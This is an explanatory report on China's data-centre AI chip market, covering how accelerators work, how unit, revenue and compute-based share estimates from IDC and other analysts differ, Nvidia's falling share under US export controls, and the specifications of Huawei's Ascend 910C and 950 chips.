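# China's data-centre AI chip market: how fast it is growing, why its chips can be large, and how long foreign vendors can keep their share

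## What the market consists of and how it is measured

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic of artificial-intelligence models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese ones. China's data-centre AI chip market consists of sales of these processors to the companies and public bodies that run large data centres in China. Nvidia, an American firm, used to supply nearly all of them. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, put its share before the US export controls at about 95%, in an interview quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% of the units shipped, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Estimates of how much share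 Nvidia has lost depend a good deal on what is counted.

A language model is mostly large tables of numbers, called weights. To process one token (a word or a piece of a word), the processor takes a list of numbers x that represents the token and multiplies it by a table W. Each entry of the result is a sum computed from one row of the table, such as y₁ = W₁₁x₁ + W₁₂x₂ + …, so the processor repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes almost 17 million of these steps for a single token, and a large model has hundreds of tables. The rows can be computed independently, so a chip with thousands of multipliers can use them all at once. Training a model means doing this over an enormous body of text and correcting the weights along the way, while inference means running the finished model for users.

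### Who buys and who sells

Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are the biggest buyers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to a source in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), but new American restrictions led all three companies to start moving money to Chinese suppliers. Before that, Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026) had reported that ByteDance would spend a larger share of its budget on domestic chips. State-backed computing centres also create demand. The government's Eastern Data, Western Compute programme puts data centres in the interior to serve the coast, and TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) lists it alongside the internet companies' investment as a driver of the market.

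Smaller firms that develop models, such as Z.AI and Moonshot AI, also need accelerators, but they have relied on renting them abroad. If a Chinese developer trains a model on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, a count of shipments into China should miss those chips. AsiaOne describes this renting as a crucial workaround for developers of cutting-edge models. Washington moved to block it in November 2026 with the rule on remote access described in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Until then, at least, Nvidia probably accounted for a larger share of Chinese AI work than of chip shipments to China.

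The foreign vendors are Nvidia and, far behind it, its American rival AMD. IDC tracks 11 Chinese vendors, of which Huawei is the largest. T-Head is Alibaba's chip unit and Kunlunxin is Baidu's, while Cambricon and Hygon are listed chip companies. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* lists two smaller firms from IDC's data, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, and TrendForce adds Moore Threads, Biren and Enflame. Several buyers are therefore also sellers. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head's chips, Tencent backs Enflame, and ByteDance designs its own accelerators. When a cloud company stops buying from Nvidia, the order may go to its own subsidiary without other vendors competing for it.

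"Domestic" refers to where a vendor designs its chips, which may not be where they are made. Most vendors own no factory and send their designs to a foundry, a contract manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China. Every market survey counts the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, as a Chinese accelerator, but a teardown cited by the research group Epoch AI found that it contained processor silicon from TSMC and memory from the Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. The domestic share can therefore rise without a matching rise in Chinese manufacturing.

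### What is inside an accelerator

"Chip" can mean either a piece of silicon or the finished device built around it. Nvidia's 2022 flagship, the H100, illustrates the difference.

A die is a piece of silicon cut from a wafer, the thin disc on which a foundry prints circuits. The H100 has one logic die, the part that does the arithmetic. It measures 814 square millimetres and holds 80 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA (2022). Lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer, can print a die of up to about 850 square millimetres in one exposure. This maximum is called the reticle limit, and the H100's die is close to it.

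The number of transistors that fit into that area depends on the process node, meaning the generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC makes the H100 on a process it calls 4N. Nodes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors, but the number no longer measures any part of a transistor, so density is the more useful figure. The H100 averages about 98 million transistors per square millimetre (80 billion divided by 814). For newer processes, Epoch AI gives 224 million for TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin generation, and 113 million for N+3, the best process SMIC has in mass production. These last two figures are ratings of the process, and a finished chip usually averages less, so N+3's rating does not mean that SMIC can make denser chips than the H100. By these ratings, N3P is about twice as dense as N+3.

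Five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, sit beside the logic die. Each stack is a pile of memory dies, and thousands of short wires connect it to the logic die through an interposer, a layer of silicon under both. The H100's HBM holds 80 gigabytes and delivers about 3 terabytes a second.

An accelerator with plenty of computing power but slow memory is a poor buy for much of inference. Suppose a model's weights fill all 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory. At two bytes per weight, that is 40 billion weights, and the chip has to read every one of them to produce one token for one user. At 3,000 gigabytes a second, this takes about 27 milliseconds. The arithmetic is 40 billion multiplications and as many additions, which take less than a tenth of a millisecond at the H100's rating of roughly 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The multipliers would sit idle more than 99%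 of the time. Operators reduce the idle time by serving many users in one pass, so that the chip uses each weight for more calculations per read, but memory speed still limits much of inference.

Die, memory and interposer together make up the package, the finished device. A package may hold more than one logic die. The Ascend 910C has two (*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod*, 2025), which share eight stacks of memory (*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, 2025). Vendors are inconsistent about whether they count dies or packages. Nvidia announced its Rubin rack in 2025 as the NVL144, counting dies, and renamed it NVL72 the next year, counting packages, although the number of chips had not changed.

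### Units, revenue and computing power

Most headlines about market share are based on units shipped. A unit, or "card" in IDC's reports, is one accelerator, whatever its performance. The count depends on which accelerators are included. IDC counts 1.65 million cards shipped by Chinese vendors in 2025. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* counts only "high-end cloud AI accelerators" and forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million in 2026, up 136%. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, a little over half of IDC's count. Measuring growth from IDC's 2025 count to DIGITIMES's 2026 forecast would therefore give 29% instead of 136%.

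Revenue weights each unit by its price. In one sense it is the most reliable of the numbers, because listed companies have to publish it. Caixin Global's *China's AI Chipmakers Are Turning Self-Reliance Into Sales* (2026), for example, could draw on reporting by audited companies rather than analysts' models when it described Cambricon's revenue more than doubling.

Half-year results need not be audited, but they are still the companies' own figures. A company's revenue differs from the market's revenue, however, because Hygon also sells ordinary server processors, and the chips T-Head supplies to Alibaba may never have a market price. Prices also rise in a shortage, so revenue can grow while no more computing reaches customers. Huang's valuation of the Chinese market at $50 billion, repeated in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), also measures the market in money rather than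 computing power.

Total computing power is the sum of the chips' speeds, which Epoch AI expresses in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's rated speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second, then multiplies by the number of chips. For the 910C, which has no native support for the 8-bit format, it compares 16-bit speeds instead. The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship of 2026, comes to about half an H100. Epoch AI uses "dense" speeds. Vendors also quote "sparse" speeds, which are twice as high because they assume that the chip can skip half the multiplications.

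An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Vendors A and B each sell 100,000 accelerators in a year. A's chip equals 4.5 H100s and costs $40,000, while B's equals half an H100 and costs $20,000.

| Measure | Vendor A | Vendor B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| Revenue | $4 billion | $2 billion | 33% |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 450,000 | 50,000 | 10% |

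If a vendor has a share u of the units and its rival's chips are r times as powerful, its share of the computing power is u / (u + r(1 − u)). Here r is 9. If B doubles its shipments while A's stay the same, B will have two-thirds of the units and half the revenue. That would make it the market leader by units, but with only 18% of the computing power. To match A's computing power, B would have to ship 900,000 chips.

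Huawei's share of output is much smaller when measured in computing power than in units. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million units in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, which gives Huawei a fifth of the two firms' combined units. In H100-equivalents, the estimates are 880,000 and 23 million, and Huawei's share falls below 4%. These figures cover worldwide output, and the ratio does not carry over to China, where Nvidia is not allowed to sell its best products. Nvidia's average chip in the estimate equals 3.9 H100s, but the H200, which the US government now considers for export case by case under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and so counts as one.

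IDC did not specify which chips make up Nvidia's 34% of Chinese units, as 凤凰网 points out, or say whether the count includes the newer B200 and B300. Assuming all other vendors' chips match Huawei's average of about 0.59 H100s, Nvidia's share of computing power would be about 47% if its chips were all H200s and about 77% if they resembled its worldwide mix. Weaker models cut down for the Chinese market would pull the share below either figure.

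Some differences between analysts' estimates are harder to explain. The brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia's 2025 share at about 40%, while IDC's unit count implies roughly 55%. ABC News, which reported Bernstein's figure, does not say whether it measures units or revenue. Using revenue would not normally explain the lower figure, because Nvidia's chips cost more and its share of revenue should be higher than its share of units. It seems more likely that the two firms include different products or different routes into the country.

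H100-equivalents are also an incomplete measure, because they count only rated arithmetic speed and ignore memory, software and the links between chips. Nvidia's B300 is rated at 6.75 times the speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT on 4-bit numbers, but its memory is only twice as fast, and the chip costs perhaps twice as much. For work limited by memory speed, the Huawei chip is a much closer rival than its arithmetic speed suggests. Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

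### The argument about foreign vendors

US export controls limit which accelerators China may buy and which machines it may buy to make its own. The controls began with Huawei in 2019 and then widened to China in general. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes a later package that tightened both limits.

Foreign vendors may lose the Chinese market anyway, because Chinese firms' chips are getting better and their shipments are rising quickly. A data-centre chip can also be far larger than a phone chip (the H100's die has about six times the area of the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone processor), so a designer limited to an older process can partly make up for lower transistor density with a larger die.

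Nvidia's share does not depend only on how good Chinese chips are. It could collapse without any improvement in those chips if Washington stopped the sales or Beijing told companies not to buy. It could also hold up against much better Chinese chips if manufacturers could not make enough of them, and AsiaOne's sources say that domestic production already falls short of demand.

A data centre may have the space, power and cooling for a large chip even if a factory cannot make one at an acceptable cost. Flaws land all over a wafer, and a single bad one can ruin a whole die, so a large die is more likely to fail. Huawei's 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while its successor, the 950, has two of about 400, although data centres had not become any less able to house large chips. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas the 950 depends much more on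 SMIC. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason for the smaller dies is yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work.

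## How fast shipments and revenue have grown

Accelerator shipments to data centres in China rose only about 5% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, but Chinese vendors' shipments nearly doubled. Most of that increase made up for lost Nvidia shipments, so it is better evidence that buyers changed suppliers than that they bought much more.

### IDC's figures, 2022 to 2026

IDC's numbers for 2022 to 2024 measure revenue from accelerated servers, which are complete machines containing accelerators. From 2025, the data also include counts of the accelerators themselves. Italics mark figures calculated from IDC's numbers, and a dash marks a missing figure.

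| Period | Server revenue | All accelerators | Nvidia | Chinese vendors | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6.7 billion | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | $9.4 billion | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | $19 billion | – | – | – | – |
| First half of 2025 | $16 billion | over 1.9 million | *1.2 million* (62%) | *0.67 million* (35%) | over 300,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | – | *2.1 million* | *1.0 million* | *0.98 million* | *410,000 to 510,000* |
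| All of 2025 | – | 4.0 million | 2.2 million (55%) | 1.65 million (41%) | 812,000 (*20%*) |
| First half of 2026 | – | 2.008 million | 678,000 (34%) | *1.25 million (62%)* | 572,000 (28%) |

The figures for the first half of 2025 come from a China Daily article that the World Internet Conference republished, and those for the full year come from the Reuters story in Khaleej Times. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) gives the fullest account of the first half of 2026, also based on an IDC report that Reuters obtained.

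Growth rates calculated from the revenue column are wrong because IDC seems to have later lowered its 2022 figures. Li Panpan's *IDC: China’s accelerated server market will reach $16.4 billion in 2027* gives revenue of $6.7 billion for 2022, and Zhitongcaijing's *IDC: In 2023, China's accelerated server market grew 104% year-on-year* (2024) gives $9.4 billion for 2023. That is a rise of 40%, but IDC announced 104%, which implies 2022 revenue of about $4.6 billion, almost a third less than its first figure. Servers with accelerators other than GPUs have the same problem. IDC first gave $700 million for 2022, then reported growth of 49% to just over $700 million in 2023, which implies about $470 million for 2022.

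The 2024 figure comes from a report by IDC and the server maker Inspur, which the journalist 谷业凯 summarised. It measures the "AI computing market", and its growth rate of 86.9% implies $10.2 billion for 2023, so the definition is probably a little wider. The market was 3.8 times as large in 2024 as in 2022 if we multiply IDC's growth rates, or 2.8 times as large if we divide the raw figures. Either way, it grew very quickly while still depending mainly on Nvidia.

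The same report put China's installed AI computing power at 725.3 exaflops in 2024 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second), up 74.1%, and forecast 1,037.3 for 2025. That forecast means China would add 312 exaflops in 2025, almost the same as the roughly 309 it added in 2024.

### The first half of 2026

The 1.9 million units that China Daily reported for early 2025 must have been accelerators, although it described them as part of a server market. According to 劉, GPU shipments fell 26% to 991,000 in the first half of 2026, which implies 1.34 million a year earlier. Shipments of other accelerators rose almost 80% to 1.016 million, from roughly 570,000. Total accelerator shipments therefore grew 5%, from 1.91 million in the first half of 2025 to 2.008 million in the first half of 2026.

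Nvidia's shipments fell 44%, from about 1.21 million cards to 678,000, a loss of about 530,000. All other vendors together gained about 630,000. More than four-fifths of that gain offset Nvidia's loss, so the market grew by only about 100,000 cards. The new cards are mostly weaker than the ones they replaced, so the computing power China bought may not have grown.

劉 does not give a combined figure for Chinese vendors, but it can be estimated from the other numbers. Vendors other than Nvidia shipped 1.33 million cards, or 66% of the market, so Chinese vendors had at most that share. The six Chinese vendors whose shipments or rough range appeared in the press together had at least 48%. Apart from Nvidia, the only foreign vendor in IDC's 2025 count was AMD, with 4%. If AMD kept that share, Chinese vendors shipped about 1.25 million cards, or 62% of the market. That would be about 87% more cards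 than a year before. The 62% share agrees with the headline of 中金在线's *AI芯片行业：国产化率升至逾60%推理成需求主引擎* (2026), which puts the domestic share above 60%.

Huawei's growth rate is less certain than its shipments. It shipped 572,000 cards, compared with "more than 300,000" a year earlier, but the original Chinese, 30多万, can mean anything up to 400,000. The increase could therefore be anywhere from 43% to 90%. If Huawei's share of domestic shipments in the first half of 2025 was the same as its 49% share for the full year, it shipped about 330,000 cards in that half and has since grown by roughly 75%.

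Chinese vendors' shipments grew more slowly when measured against the previous six months than year on year, rising by a little over a quarter from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Huawei's rose by between 12% and 39%, Nvidia's fell by about a third, and the market shrank slightly. Part of this may be seasonal, but one year of half-yearly counts is too little to tell. Still, a good part of the year-on-year increase had already happened by the end of 2025.

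Growth was also uneven among the smaller vendors. T-Head shipped 133,000 cards in the first half of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026), which reprinted a report from Southern Metropolis Daily. It shipped 265,000 in all of 2025, so its rate was about the same. Cambricon grew much faster, as its 5% of the market in the first half of 2026 was a little under 100,000 cards, compared with 116,000 in all of 2025. Kunlunxin also shipped 116,000 in 2025, and about 80,000 in the first half of 2026. Nine of the 11 Chinese vendors shipped more than in the first half of 2025.

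### GPUs and other accelerators

For the first time, GPUs made up less than half of the accelerators shipped. GPUs are programmable processors originally designed for computer graphics, while the other accelerators are built more narrowly for AI. IDC puts Huawei's Ascend chips in the second group, along with those of T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon. The split between the two groups is therefore largely one between Nvidia and Huawei, and is weak evidence that Chinese customers are turning away from GPUs as a type of chip.

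GPU vendors other than Nvidia more than doubled their shipments, from about 130,000 cards in the first half of 2025 to 313,000 in the first half of 2026. These figures are the GPU total minus Nvidia's cards. Some of the remaining cards are AMD's, but the rest must come from Chinese GPU companies such as Moore Threads and MetaX.

One of IDC's percentages does not fit the others. 劉 reports that Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon have 95% of the Chinese market for accelerators other than GPUs, which would be 965,000 cards. Their shipments add up to at most 895,000, or 88%. Perhaps the 95% refers to revenue.

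IDC expects total shipments to grow 19% in 2026 and GPU shipments to fall 9%. Growth of 19% would bring the total to just under 4.8 million accelerators, of which about 2.75 million would have to ship in the second half, 31% more than in the second half of 2025. Shipments grew 5% in the first half, so the forecast depends on a sharp acceleration.

IDC's forecast also depends on a recovery in GPU shipments. Nvidia and AMD alone shipped 2.36 million cards in 2025, nearly all of them GPUs, and 91% of that is 2.15 million. Only 991,000 had shipped by June, so vendors would have to ship at least 1.16 million in the second half. Shipments of other accelerators would have to grow by about 60% or more over the year. IDC made the forecast before Washington's new restrictions in November, which make the GPU recovery look doubtful.

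### Revenue

Huawei expects to sell about $12 billion of AI chips in 2026, up 60% from $7.5 billion in 2025. The forecast is based on orders already received from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Orders are better evidence than an analyst's projection, though Huawei still has to deliver the chips.

Dividing the 2025 revenue by IDC's count of 812,000 cards gives an average price of about $9,200. At that price, Huawei would need to ship 1.3 million cards in 2026 to reach $12 billion, which leaves 730,000 for the second half. But Tom's Hardware also reports that strong demand has raised the price of the Ascend 950PR, the 950 version meant mainly for inference, by about 20%. If Huawei's average price rose by the same percentage, 1.08 million cards would be enough, and shipments could be lower in the second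 half than in the first. Revenue growth of 60% could therefore mean unit growth of about 33% to 60%, depending on the price.

Cambricon has had the highest growth rates. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that its revenue had risen 4,300%, to 44 times its level a year earlier. Growth that fast is possible only from a small base. The more recent growth that Caixin Global described, slightly more than a doubling, is a much better guide to Cambricon's current growth.

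Moore Threads' revenue rose 147% to 1.736 billion yuan ($257 million) in the first half of 2026, more than its revenue for all of 2025 (Global Times, *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*, 2026). Its gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what it sold, rose only 104% to 989 million yuan, so its gross margin fell from about 69% to 57%. The company still made a loss, but it was 96% smaller than a year earlier.

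Southern Metropolis Daily put Moore Threads' shipments for the half-year at between 50,000 and 100,000 cards. Even if all its revenue came from data-centre accelerators and it shipped only 50,000 of them, it would have earned about $5,100 per card, little more than half of Huawei's average.

Estimates of the whole market's value differ much more. Huang told investors in August 2025 that China was a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia that year and that he would expect it to grow by about 50% a year. Five years of such growth would bring it to $380 billion in 2030. Morgan Stanley expects a market of $67 billion in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. That would be growth of only 6% a year from Huang's $50 billion.

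Huang was describing what Nvidia could sell if it were free to offer competitive products, which is much more than anyone was selling. IDC and Inspur had forecast $25.9 billion for China's AI computing market in 2025, about half of Huang's figure, even though their forecast covers more than chips. Huang was also arguing against export controls at the time and had reason to make the lost market sound large. Morgan Stanley's figure seems to refer to the domestic chip industry, which is the more sensible reading. If Huawei has about half of that industry's revenue, the industry will earn about $24 billion in 2026 and would have to grow 29% a year to reach $67 billion by 2030.

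### Why the counts disagree

Unit counts differ most for Chinese accelerators in 2025. IDC counts 1.65 million, while the forecast in DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) implies 900,000. DIGITIMES counts only "high-end" accelerators, but the public abstract does not define the term, so readers cannot directly check how many accelerators it excludes.

DIGITIMES must leave out a large group of cards, however, because IDC's figure for Huawei alone is 90% of DIGITIMES's figure for all Chinese vendors. If DIGITIMES counted all of Huawei's cards, the other vendors would make up only about 10% of its total. It expects Huawei to have only a little over half of the total in 2026, so it probably leaves out many of Huawei's cards too. The excluded cards are most likely cheaper ones for light inference work.

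IDC's revenue figures also suggest that its count includes many cheap cards. Server revenue was $16 billion in the first half of 2025, or about $8,400 for each of the 1.9 million accelerators. That is less than Huawei's average revenue per chip, even though it also covers a share of the rest of the server.

If vendors are moving from cheap cards to expensive ones, high-end shipments will grow faster than total shipments, so DIGITIMES' forecast of 136% growth can be consistent with much slower growth in IDC's count. DIGITIMES' narrower count is probably more useful for judging whether Chinese vendors can replace Nvidia, since a light inference card does not replace an H200. DIGITIMES also expects Chinese vendors to have about 13% of the world market in 2026, which implies a world total of roughly 16 million high-end accelerators.

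Company filings are another check on IDC's figures. Iluvatar CoreX, one of the smaller GPU companies, reported that it had delivered 52,000 chips by the end of June 2025, according to the article on the World Internet Conference's site. IDC puts its share of Chinese vendors' 2025 shipments at 3%, or about 50,000 cards. If that is right, Iluvatar shipped nearly as many cards in 2025 as it had in its whole history up to the middle of that year. A fast-growing company could do this, but IDC's count may also be somewhat high.

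Estimates for 2024 are not comparable with IDC's later counts. China added at least a million AI chips that year, 70% from Nvidia and 30% from Huawei, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*. An increase from one million to IDC's 4 million for 2025 would mean that shipments quadrupled in a year for which IDC and Inspur forecast revenue growth of 36%. The million is a minimum, and it evidently leaves out many cards that IDC counts.

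Analysts disagree about shares as well as totals. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, puts foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market at 34% in 2025 and 21% in 2026. TrendForce splits the rest between chip suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon, with 46% in 2025 and 56% in 2026, and chips that internet companies design for themselves, with 20% and 23%. TrendForce's 34% is not comparable with IDC's 34% for Nvidia, which is for a different year and a different measure.

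| Estimate of the domestic share | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IDC, accelerator cards | 41% | *about 62%* (first half) |
| TrendForce, AI server market | 66% | 79% (forecast) |
| Morgan Stanley, self-sufficiency in AI chips | 35% | 45% (forecast) |

The Morgan Stanley figures come from an October 2026 research note described in Southern Metropolis Daily. The headline on Li's July article in DIGITIMES gave the Chinese share as above 50%, between the two other estimates for the year.

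For 2025, TrendForce's figure for the domestic share is 25 percentage points higher than IDC's. Chips that internet companies design for themselves may be part of the reason, because they often go straight into the company's own data centres, where outsiders can easily miss them. IDC gives T-Head and Kunlunxin a combined 10% or so of the market, half of TrendForce's figure for all such chips. But missed chips cannot explain the whole gap. If foreign shipments were 2.36 million, as IDC reports, TrendForce's 34% foreign share would require a total market of 6.9 million accelerators, and IDC would have had to miss 2.9 million Chinese ones. TrendForce must be measuring something else, such as servers or their value, and Deng's article does not explain what.

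Morgan Stanley's figures are lower than IDC's, which a narrower definition of "self-sufficiency" would explain. IDC counts a chip designed by Huawei and made by TSMC as domestic, but it would be odd to count that chip towards China's self-sufficiency. Measuring by value instead of units would also lower the share. Southern Metropolis Daily does not give the bank's definition, but it reports a forecast of 4.8 million domestic chips in 2027, nearly three times IDC's count for 2025.

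Forecasts of the market's growth differ for similar reasons. In December 2025, TrendForce projected that China's market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. IDC expects 19% growth for accelerators of all kinds.

### Nvidia's "zero" share

The widest disagreement is between IDC and Nvidia. Huang said on a podcast of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy organisation, that "In China, we have now dropped to zero", and Tom's Hardware took this to confirm that Nvidia's share had collapsed. In its annual report for the 2026 financial year, Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, and it assumed no revenue from data-centre computing there in its outlook. However, IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in the first half of 2026, more than for any other vendor.

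Huang may have meant Nvidia's direct sales at the time, and in that sense he was roughly right. No H200 had reached a Chinese customer when Tom's Hardware published its article, although Washington had licensed the sales. Nvidia later delivered some, but an executive said they brought in less than 1% of the company's data-centre revenue, according to Southern Metropolis Daily.

The 678,000 cards IDC counted in China cannot be those H200s. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's world output at 5.9 million chips for 2026, or about 2.95 million per half-year, so IDC's count would be 23% of the half-year total. For those cards to bring in less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, they would have to sell for about a thirtieth of the price of its other chips.

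Most of the cards must therefore have reached China without Nvidia reporting them as data-centre sales there. Server makers may have used up stock they bought before the restrictions. Chinese buyers may also have obtained cards through companies in other countries, or fitted servers with cards that Nvidia sells for workstations and games. IDC has not identified the products, so there is no way to divide the total among these explanations.

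Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, said in September 2026 that Nvidia's share in China was hard to measure, but that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia, based on the data Huawei could collect. IDC's count for the first half had Nvidia ahead by 106,000 cards. Both could be right about the cards they counted if Huawei's data miss those that arrive through indirect routes.

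## How much the chips themselves have improved

Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, is better than its predecessor, the 910C, at some kinds of work and worse at others, differences that a count of cards doesn't show. Unlike the 910C, the 950 has circuits for compact number formats. But one of its two versions reads memory at half the 910C's speed, and in H100-equivalents either version counts for about a third less than a 910C.

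### The main specifications

Speeds in the table below are in trillions of operations a second and exclude the doubling for sparsity. Italics mark calculated figures, and dashes mark missing ones.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 376 | – | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | *0.38* |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 to 780 | – | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | *0.76 to 0.79* |
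| Huawei Ascend 950PR | – | 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | *0.51* |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | – | 1,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | *0.51* |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | about 315 | – | 80 GB | – | *0.32* |
| T-Head Zhenwu 810E | – | – | 96 GB | – | – |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | *0.15* |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | *1* |
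| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | *5,000* | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | *2.5* |

*Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by Huawei's rotating chairman, gives the speeds of the two 950s. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the 16-bit speeds of the older Ascends, the H100 and the B300. Cambricon and T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit, publish much less. The figures for Cambricon's Siyuan 590 are outside estimates, which put it level with Nvidia's A100 of 2020. Alibaba announced the Zhenwu 810E without an arithmetic speed, so only its memory can be compared.

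Arithmetic speed matters most for training. The chip reads a weight from memory once and then uses it on thousands of tokens, so the multipliers stay busy. As a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token of text, two to compute the output and four to work out the corrections to the weights. A chip that is twice as fast should finish in about half the time if the software and the links between chips keep up.

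Memory size determines how many chips a model needs. A finished model with 8-bit weights takes one byte per weight, so a 950DT could hold 144 billion weights if it held nothing else. Training with a common method takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the chip also stores corrections and running averages. A 950DT then has room for only about nine billion weights.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a trained model can generate text, since the chip has to read the weights again for every token. Shorter number formats help here too, because they take up less memory. They also need simpler circuits, but they produce larger rounding errors, which developers accept more readily when running a model than when training one.

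### Uneven progress

The 910C has exactly twice the 910B's memory and bandwidth, and twice its speed by Blablová and Rahman's figures. It consists of two 910B chips in one package, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). The gain therefore came from packaging rather than better silicon.

The 950 is a new design, with less silicon than the 910C because Huawei made the dies smaller. Xu did not give its 16-bit speed, but chips usually run 16-bit numbers at half their 8-bit speed, which would be about 500 trillion operations a second, a third less than the 910C. With 8-bit numbers, the 950 is about 30% faster, because the 910C has to process them in 16 bits unless the developer converts the model to 8-bit integers, which the 910C supports. With 4-bit numbers, the 950 reaches 2,000 trillion operations a second and is more than 2.5 times as fast as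 the 910C.

Whether Huawei has gained on Nvidia depends on the starting year. Blablová and Rahman argue that Chinese chips have narrowed the gap from a factor of about ten in 2018 to three in 2025. In their own table, however, Huawei has lost ground since 2019. That year's Ascend 910 did 256 trillion 16-bit operations a second, twice as many as the V100, Nvidia's best chip at the time. By 2022 Nvidia's H100 was 2.6 times as fast as the 910B, and by 2024 its B200 was three times as fast as the 910C. TSMC made the first Ascend 910 on its 7-nanometre process, as Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* points out, and Huawei fell behind after sanctions cut it off from ordinary business with TSMC.

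Blablová and Rahman also thought Chinese chips could match Western ones in memory bandwidth as soon as the next generation if trends held, though they warned that export controls on memory were an obstacle. That generation has now arrived, and it has not caught up. The 950DT has a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, compared with 8 for the B300 and 22 for Nvidia's Rubin.

### Why the 950 comes in two versions

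A language model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. The chip can apply each weight it reads to every token of the prompt, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In the second, called decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip has to reread the weights and the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, so memory bandwidth is usually the limit.

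Prefill and decode use the same chip very differently. Suppose a model has 30 billion weights of one byte each, the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the answer has 1,000. Prefill takes two operations per weight per token, or 600 trillion operations. Decode reads all 30 gigabytes of weights once for each answer token, or 1,000 times. The times below assume one user and perfect software, and ignore the KV cache.

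| Chip | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | *0.8 seconds* | *9.4 seconds* |
| Ascend 950PR | *0.6 seconds* | *18.8 seconds* |
| Ascend 950DT | *0.6 seconds* | *7.5 seconds* |
| Nvidia H20 | *2.0 seconds* | *7.5 seconds* |
| Nvidia H200 | *0.3 seconds* | *6.3 seconds* |
| Nvidia B300 | *0.1 seconds* | *3.8 seconds* |

The 950PR and the 950DT use the same die and process prompts equally fast, but the 950PR takes 2.5 times as long to generate the answer. An operator can therefore process prompts on 950PRs and send the resulting KV cache to 950DTs, which generate the answers. This way, the operator pays for the 950DT's more expensive memory only where it saves time.

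Xu presented the split as a response to customers' needs. He argued that processing AI agents' increasingly long prompts and running recommendation systems for shops and social media both take much arithmetic but little memory bandwidth, so a chip with cheaper memory would save operators money. He said the 950DT was meant for training. Epoch AI thinks the shortage of HBM explains the design. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HBM, but Epoch AI infers from a purported photograph that it sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

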